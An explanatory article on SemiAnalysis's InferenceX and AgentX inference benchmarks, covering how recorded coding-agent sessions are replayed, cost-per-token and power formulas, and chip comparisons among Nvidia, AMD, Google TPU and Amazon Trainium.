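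AgentX, the workload SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, replays recorded sessions. Staff volunteers sent their Claude Code and Codex traffic through a program that logged each request. The program recorded about 8,300 sessions, with 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens, which would have cost more than $3 million. The "$3 million dataset" in the article's subtitle refers to this whole collection. The published benchmark uses 393 of the Claude Code sessions, about 5% of all the sessions recorded.

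SemiAnalysis could not publish its employees' prompts and code, so it divided each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a hash, a value calculated from the text that does not reveal the text itself. Each hash depends on its own block and all the blocks before it, so the hashes of two prompts match only until the first block where their text differs.

Suppose one request has 6,400 tokens, or 100 blocks, and the next has 110 blocks, of which the first 100 match. The server can take 6,400 tokens from its cache and read only the 640 new ones. During a replay, the client fills the blocks with made-up coding text and gives matching blocks the same text, so the server can reuse as much of its work as it could with the original requests.

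The recordings also keep the pauses while the agent runs a tool, and the subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for smaller jobs. If the main agent waited for a subagent in the recording, it waits in the replay too. Anthropic had to add labels to Claude Code's requests to make this possible. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that without these labels, a session with several subagents looks like several unrelated conversations.

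AgentX sets load by the number of sessions running at once. Fifty sessions can produce more than 50 simultaneous requests when subagents are active, and fewer when agents are waiting for tools. Because each request waits for earlier ones, a faster server gets further through the sessions and may process a slightly different mix of work. This difference matters most at low load, where there are fewer requests to average over.

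Before measuring, the client starts each session at a point between 25% and 75% of the way through and sends enough requests to fill the caches. SemiAnalysis then measures for an hour. The public version of the client accepts any run of at least 15 minutes and uses 30 by default. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*, the client's documentation, also gives a different default for the starting point, which can be anywhere in the session. Anyone checking a dashboard result therefore has to match SemiAnalysis's settings. The client marks runs that follow its rules as valid, but NVIDIA calls this mark "a guideline, not a certification".

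Made-up text would give misleading results for speculative decoding, so AgentX fixes the number of correct guesses at the average for real coding text. The client also forces the server to write exactly as many tokens as the recording contains, so a model that naturally writes longer answers than Claude isn't penalized.

### What the sessions look like

The median request in the 393 sessions has 444 output tokens and about 142,000 input tokens, 17 times as many as the longest prompt in the original tests. The median pause between turns is 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the pauses last more than a minute. Subagents appear in 44% of the sessions.

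The requests that reach a server vary with the model and the run. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, Quilici and colleagues reported these lengths:

| | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 88,000 | 272,000 | 404,000 | 675,000 |
| Output tokens | 413 | 2,200 | 3,700 | 8,600 |

When servers worked well, they read more than 90% of the input from cache. With 384 sessions running, Nvidia's B300 read 91% from its own memory and another 1.4% from DRAM. The B200 has less memory and could hold about half as many tokens. With 196 sessions, it read 73% from its own memory and nearly 20% from DRAM. The totals are almost equal, but reading from DRAM is slower.

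### How far one firm's sessions represent other users

All 393 sessions come from a single company whose staff are heavy users of AI. They use agents for financial modeling, research and social media as well as programming. SemiAnalysis also left out sessions with more than 10 subagents running at once and sessions with fewer than 20 requests, which excludes quick questions and small repairs.

An independent collection suggests that the prompt lengths and cache reuse are typical of coding agents. SyFI TraceLab, hosted by the University of Washington, has 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 52 users. They average about 172,000 input tokens per step, compared with about 179,000 tokens per request in SemiAnalysis's full collection. The agents in the SyFI sessions read 95.6% of their input from cache. Prompt length and cache reuse largely determine how much memory and computation a server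 needs, so the agreement is good evidence that AgentX is a realistic test of long coding sessions.

The replay is weaker evidence for agents other than Claude Code. Claude Code adds many instructions of its own to each prompt, while some rival programs add very few. A customer-service agent may have short conversations and long waits for a human reply. The replay caps each idle period at five minutes to fit the test into an hour, so it can't measure how well a server handles users who return after longer breaks.

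SemiAnalysis also can't see everything that reaches Anthropic's servers, including the model's hidden reasoning and the exact number of tokens in an image, so it uses estimates instead. Quilici and colleagues plan to build a larger collection from more models and agent programs.

### Chips and models covered

In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis listed 14 chips and systems and 22 models:

| Chip maker | Chips and systems |
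|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100, H100, H200, B200, B300, GB200 NVL72, GB300 NVL72, Vera Rubin NVL72, RTX PRO 6000 |
| AMD | MI300X, MI325X, MI355X |
| Google | TPU7x |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño |

| Model family | Versions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528, V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash |
| Qwen | 3.5-397B-A17B, 3.8-Flash-Next, 3.8-27B, 3.8-27B-Eager |
| Kimi | K2.5, K2.6, K2.7-Code, K3, K3.1-Pro |
| MiniMax | M2.5, M2.7, M3, M3.1-Flash |
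| GLM | 5, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Others | gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B, Muse-Spark-Open |

Many combinations of chip and model have no results. SemiAnalysis' *Exploring Agentic Workloads* counts 167 AgentX setups across 12 models, with 6,113 measured points.

The list has no Claude or Gemini models because outsiders can't run those on their own servers. SemiAnalysis substitutes open models of similar size. In 2025 it chose DeepSeek's large model as the nearest match to OpenAI's main models, and it now uses Kimi K3 as the substitute for Anthropic's largest model. These matches are informed guesses, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' designs.

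SemiAnalysis has taken much longer than it expected to add chips from makers new to the benchmark. In October 2025 Chen and colleagues said that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium would join within two months. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis said both would come "later this year". The TPU was still missing in late August and was added that autumn, at least eight months late. Trainium was still not on the list in late November.

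## Cost and power comparisons between chips, and how far to trust them

InferenceX measures speed, but buyers pay by the hour and have a limited supply of power. SemiAnalysis therefore converts each speed into a cost per token and an output per megawatt. The cost formula is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

Suppose chip A costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second, while chip B costs $4 an hour and produces 1,500. Chip A produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at 56 cents per million. Chip B produces 5.4 million, at 74 cents per million. Chip A therefore costs less per token, even though chip B is 1.5 times as fast.

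Many real performance leads similarly shrink when cost is taken into account. On GLM 5.3, a large open model from China, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and 9,599 on AMD's MI355X, with each user receiving 130 tokens per second. The GB300 produced 79% more tokens per chip but was only 16% cheaper per token.

### Where the hourly costs come from

The hourly costs come from SemiAnalysis's paid AI TCO Model, which estimates the total cost of ownership, including purchase, hosting and electricity. Chen and colleagues give separate figures for hyperscalers that own their chips, neoclouds that own theirs, and customers who rent on three-year contracts. For owners, they spread the purchase cost over four years. Rental prices come from surveys of more than 70 GPU clouds and more than 100 of their customers.

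SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* lists these hourly costs for a hyperscaler that owns the chips:

| Chip | Cost per chip per hour |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | $0.95 |
| Nvidia H100 | $1.17 |
| Nvidia H200 | $1.22 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | $1.86 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | $2.31 |

Anyone can see these totals, but only clients can see the full breakdown. An hourly cost that is 20% too low makes the cost per token 20% too low. Users with a price quote can avoid this problem by entering their own costs on the dashboard.

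### Rated power and measured power

The power formula is:

tokens per second per megawatt = tokens per second per chip ÷ utility megawatts per chip

For example, an H100 and its share of the other equipment need 1,389 watts, or about 1,736 watts of utility power at a PUE of 1.25. If each H100 produces 1,000 tokens per second, a megawatt of utility power yields about 576,000 tokens per second.

Power has a small effect on cost. Chen and colleagues put hosting and electricity at less than 20% of the total, so a chip with 20% lower output per megawatt costs less than 4% more to run. But an operator that can't get a larger grid connection would lose 20% of its output.

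SemiAnalysis originally based all its power figures on thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power a component is designed to handle. It added up the equipment's ratings, then allowed for cooling and distribution losses. Chips usually draw less than their rating, especially while they wait for memory during decode. Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* describes 2024 tests in which an H100 server never reached its rated power while training models. A rule of thumb from those tests is to estimate power draw at 75% of the rating, though the results varied widely.

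SemiAnalysis later added readings from the chips' own sensors. Its *Energy per token* warns that these can't be compared directly with the older figures because they cover only the chips. If the H100 in the example drew 75% of its 700-watt rating, the sensors would show 0.53 joules per token, while the older method gives 1.74. The larger number is useful for deciding how many chips a site can support. Neither number measures the site's actual electricity use, which includes cooling and other equipment but is usually below the rated maximum.

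Rated power can also distort comparisons between vendors. In October 2025, running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Blackwell chips produced about 20% more tokens per megawatt than AMD's latest chips. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the gap to the 1,400-watt rating of AMD's MI355X, compared with 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200. If the MI355X runs further below its rating than the B200 does, the gap in actual energy use is smaller.

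### October 2025 and February 2026: AMD against Nvidia

AMD won some of the first comparisons. On gpt-oss-120b in FP4, the MI355X summarized documents more cheaply than the B200 at speeds below 225 tokens per second per user, which includes the 150 to 200 range that Chen and colleagues considered most practical for that model. The B200 was ahead on Llama 3 70B in FP4, and on DeepSeek R1 in FP8 it gave each user text 1.5 times as fast for the same cost per token.

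In February 2026, Patel and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 with prefill and decode on separate chips. When both the MI355X and the B200 ran SGLang in FP8, the MI355X was close to the B200 and slightly ahead in the middle of the curve. The B200 was clearly ahead when it ran Nvidia's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM.

AMD did much worse when this technique was combined with FP4. Even with speculative decoding, the MI355X matched a B200 running TensorRT-LLM without speculative decoding only between about 60 and 120 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software, which handled each technique reasonably well alone but not all of them together. Software settings can matter more than the choice of chip. In one setup, speculative decoding cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 in FP4 from 25.1 cents per million tokens to 5.7.

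In the February results, a GB300 NVL72 produced up to 100 times as many tokens per chip as an H100. That maximum came at 116 tokens per second per user, with the GB300 using FP4 and the H100 using FP8. When both used FP8, the GB300 produced up to 65 times as many.

The multiple is so large partly because of where on the curve it was measured. As a chip nears the fastest speed it can give any user, its throughput falls toward zero, and dividing by that small number gives a large ratio. Nvidia's newer chips were up to 65 times better per dollar than the H100 generation at 116 tokens per second, but 9.7 times better at 40.

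In 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised a 30-fold gain, SemiAnalysis had criticized the company for a similar comparison. It objected that Nvidia was comparing a worst case for the older chip in FP8 with a reasonable case for the new one in FP4. Patel and colleagues now concluded that Huang had promised too little. The newer chips do have a lead, but the 100-fold figure doesn't apply to a buyer who needs 40 tokens per second.

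The advantage of a 72-chip rack also depends on how fast each user receives tokens. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no performance advantage and cost more per token. At such speeds the server handles so few users at once that eight chips are enough, and the fast links among 72 no longer help.

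### August 2026: a tie that lasted less than a week

On the AgentX coding sessions, AMD and Nvidia were closest on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Until August 21, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar at the same total response time. Then Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, improved the software, and the B200 moved ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that the ranking changed within a week.

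The tie had also depended on the software, since the B200 was already ahead when it ran SGLang. The comparison also depends on speed. At 50 tokens per second per user in FP4, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the MI355X at 1.8 cents per million tokens, 138% more than the B200. These costs are very low because the token count includes input that the server reads from its cache, so they can't be compared with costs from the original tests.

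### September to November 2026: Google and Amazon

Google's Ironwood TPU (listed on the dashboard as TPU7x) was the first chip not made by AMD or Nvidia to compete with Nvidia on cost. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested it on Qwen3.5 397B in FP8, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood cost 18.1 cents per million tokens, versus 22.2 for Nvidia's B200 and 27.6 for its B300.

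The result depends heavily on SemiAnalysis's cost estimate. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was only 5% faster than the B200 but produced 50.4% more tokens per dollar. Those two figures imply an hourly cost of about $1.21 for Ironwood, compared with $1.73 for the B200. At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood would lose its lead over the B200 if it cost 23% more per hour than SemiAnalysis estimates.

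The test also left out speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode on both sides, because Google's public software did not yet support them well. When Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood with a GB300 rack that used separate chips for the two stages, the GB300 was about 30% better per dollar at medium response times. Nvidia was also ahead in FP4, which Ironwood can't run natively, though FP4 loses some accuracy. Outsiders couldn't yet reproduce the TPU results because Google's new software was still in private testing.

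In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published TPU results for AgentX:

| Model | Format on the TPU | Tokens per dollar on Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times the B200, B300 and MI355X in FP8, at 60 to 300 tokens per second per user; behind Nvidia in FP4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | Ahead of the GB300 in FP8 at every speed; about level with it in FP4 |
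| Kimi K3 | FP4 weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with the GB300 |
| Muse Spark Open | FP4 weights | Competitive with Nvidia |

Amazon's Trainium3 followed on November 27. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that it was cheaper per token than every other chip except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, at every speed on the curve. The article links to dashboard results for GLM 5.3. Trainium3 still had room to improve on time to first token, so a service that needs quick first responses might choose another chip.

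### Who tunes the entries

AMD and Nvidia, which lend much of the hardware, also submit their own setups and fix software when their chips do badly. Shan and colleagues say that after Google's first AgentX result, Nvidia engineers worked nights and weekends on a better entry. Amazon's chip designers helped validate the experiments on Trainium3. A vendor with more engineers can test more settings, so the curves partly measure how much effort each company has put into tuning a model.

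Nvidia also maintains the client program that sends AgentX requests and records the timings. The code is open source, so rivals can check it for anything that favors Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia still has an advantage if it understands the program better or can change it sooner.

The 2025 dispute over Nvidia's warm-up runs illustrates both the risk and the protection. Chen and colleagues accepted blame for not having set a rule. The open process worked, but it relied on a well-staffed competitor reading the other side's setup.

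Public logs and scripts make this kind of checking possible. Quilici and colleagues say the AgentX setups mainly follow public instructions and use official software releases, which makes it harder to win with software built only for the test. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, have both endorsed the benchmark. Their support suggests neither thinks it is rigged, but both companies also use its results to sell chips.

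SemiAnalysis has a financial interest of its own because it sells chip forecasts to investors. In an article about Google's TPU, it wrote that paying clients had learned of rising TPU orders in August 2025, well before other investors. A benchmark that makes TPUs look good could affect the same stocks. There is no evidence that SemiAnalysis has skewed its results, but an error or bias would be hardest to detect in the hourly costs, which account for most of Ironwood's lead.

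Few outside critics have challenged InferenceX by name, and most criticism is about this type of measurement in general. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026), for example, points out that the same cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures it. InferenceX partly addresses this by publishing whole curves, but a single number taken from a curve still depends on the configuration.

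### Whether AMD's ATOM should count

The main open dispute is about ATOM, AMD's own serving software. ATOM often gives AMD's best results, but SemiAnalysis says almost no customers run it. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues said it had no production users and lacked features that real services need. By August, Quilici and colleagues knew of one user, a small advertising unit at Alibaba.

AMD presents ATOM as the native serving software for its chips and offers a companion program, ATOMesh, for running prefill and decode on separate servers. ATOM lacked this feature in February. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM also comes from a chip vendor, but SemiAnalysis accepts it as a fair comparison because large services already use it.

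The choice of serving software can reverse a result. On GLM 5.3, with both vendors using SGLang, Nvidia was up to five times more cost-efficient at 150 tokens per second per user. With ATOM, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 per dollar on part of a different curve, which also counts the wait for the first token. SemiAnalysis is right to publish both results, because the ATOM result shows what AMD's chip can do and the SGLang result shows what a customer using standard software will get today.

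Quilici and colleagues overstate the SGLang gap when they say that Nvidia would be cheaper even if AMD's chips were free. If hosting and electricity are under 20% of AMD's cost, removing the rest would cut its cost to about a fifth, roughly level with Nvidia's. The claim holds only if other operating costs are substantial.

### What people use the results for

SemiAnalysis says that capacity planners at several leading AI labs download its data, but it does not name the labs. The data's effect on marketing is easier to see. IT-Online repeats Nvidia's claim, based on InferenceX, that the GB300 NVL72 has up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100 generation. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 10 times for a different model, Kimi K2.6. AMD also advertises its results, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ In the Media*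 lists a video in which AMD's head of AI product shows off an "Inference King" champion belt.

The data can also be used to make rough estimates of AI services' profit margins. Crusoe, a cloud company that supplied computing power for the benchmark, sold access to DeepSeek R1 for $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, at a speed of about 36 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues assumed that Crusoe used H200s or better with the latest serving techniques, and that it reused no cached input. On those assumptions, its costs per million tokens would be at most $0.226 for input and $2.955 for output, giving gross margins of at least 83% on input and 45% on output.

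These margins are based on the chips always being busy. If they were busy half the time, the cost per token would double. Crusoe would still have a 67% margin on input, but it would lose about 50 cents on every million output tokens. Cached input would raise the estimated margins. The calculation helps show which prices are plausible, but it can't show what Crusoe earns.

The benchmark has also led developers to improve the serving software. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes guided by AgentX. In one, TensorRT-LLM stopped converting the whole conversation into tokens again at every turn, which cut the average processing time from 185 milliseconds to 11. Some changes involve a trade-off. A new SGLang setting raised output by 141% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59. Quilici and colleagues say most of the improvements carry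 over to real services, and any user of the software can benefit from them.

### Other benchmarks

MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, is the best-known alternative. Vendors submit results in rounds, so it does not follow software changes as closely as InferenceX. Its rankings can also reflect system size. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a cluster of 512 MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek R1 in September 2026, while Nvidia entered its GB300 and GB200 systems with 288 chips. That result doesn't contradict InferenceX, because InferenceX compares output per chip and per dollar.

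In November, MLCommons released MLPerf Endpoints, a test closer to InferenceX that reports results across many levels of load. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the MLPerf Endpoints results for Vera Rubin at two different loads. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only about 32, and nine out of ten waited up to 9.2 seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the system produced only 804 in total.

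Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*) compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by raw computing speed. It expresses each chip as a number of GB300 equivalents, which makes it easy to add up the capacity of many kinds of chip. InferenceX is more useful to a buyer who has a particular model, response speed and price in mind.

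The benchmarks overlap too little to check thoroughly against each other, but their results agree that Vera Rubin is ahead of the GB300. Vera Rubin was 95% faster in the September MLPerf round, and it was the only chip that beat Trainium3 on cost in InferenceX.
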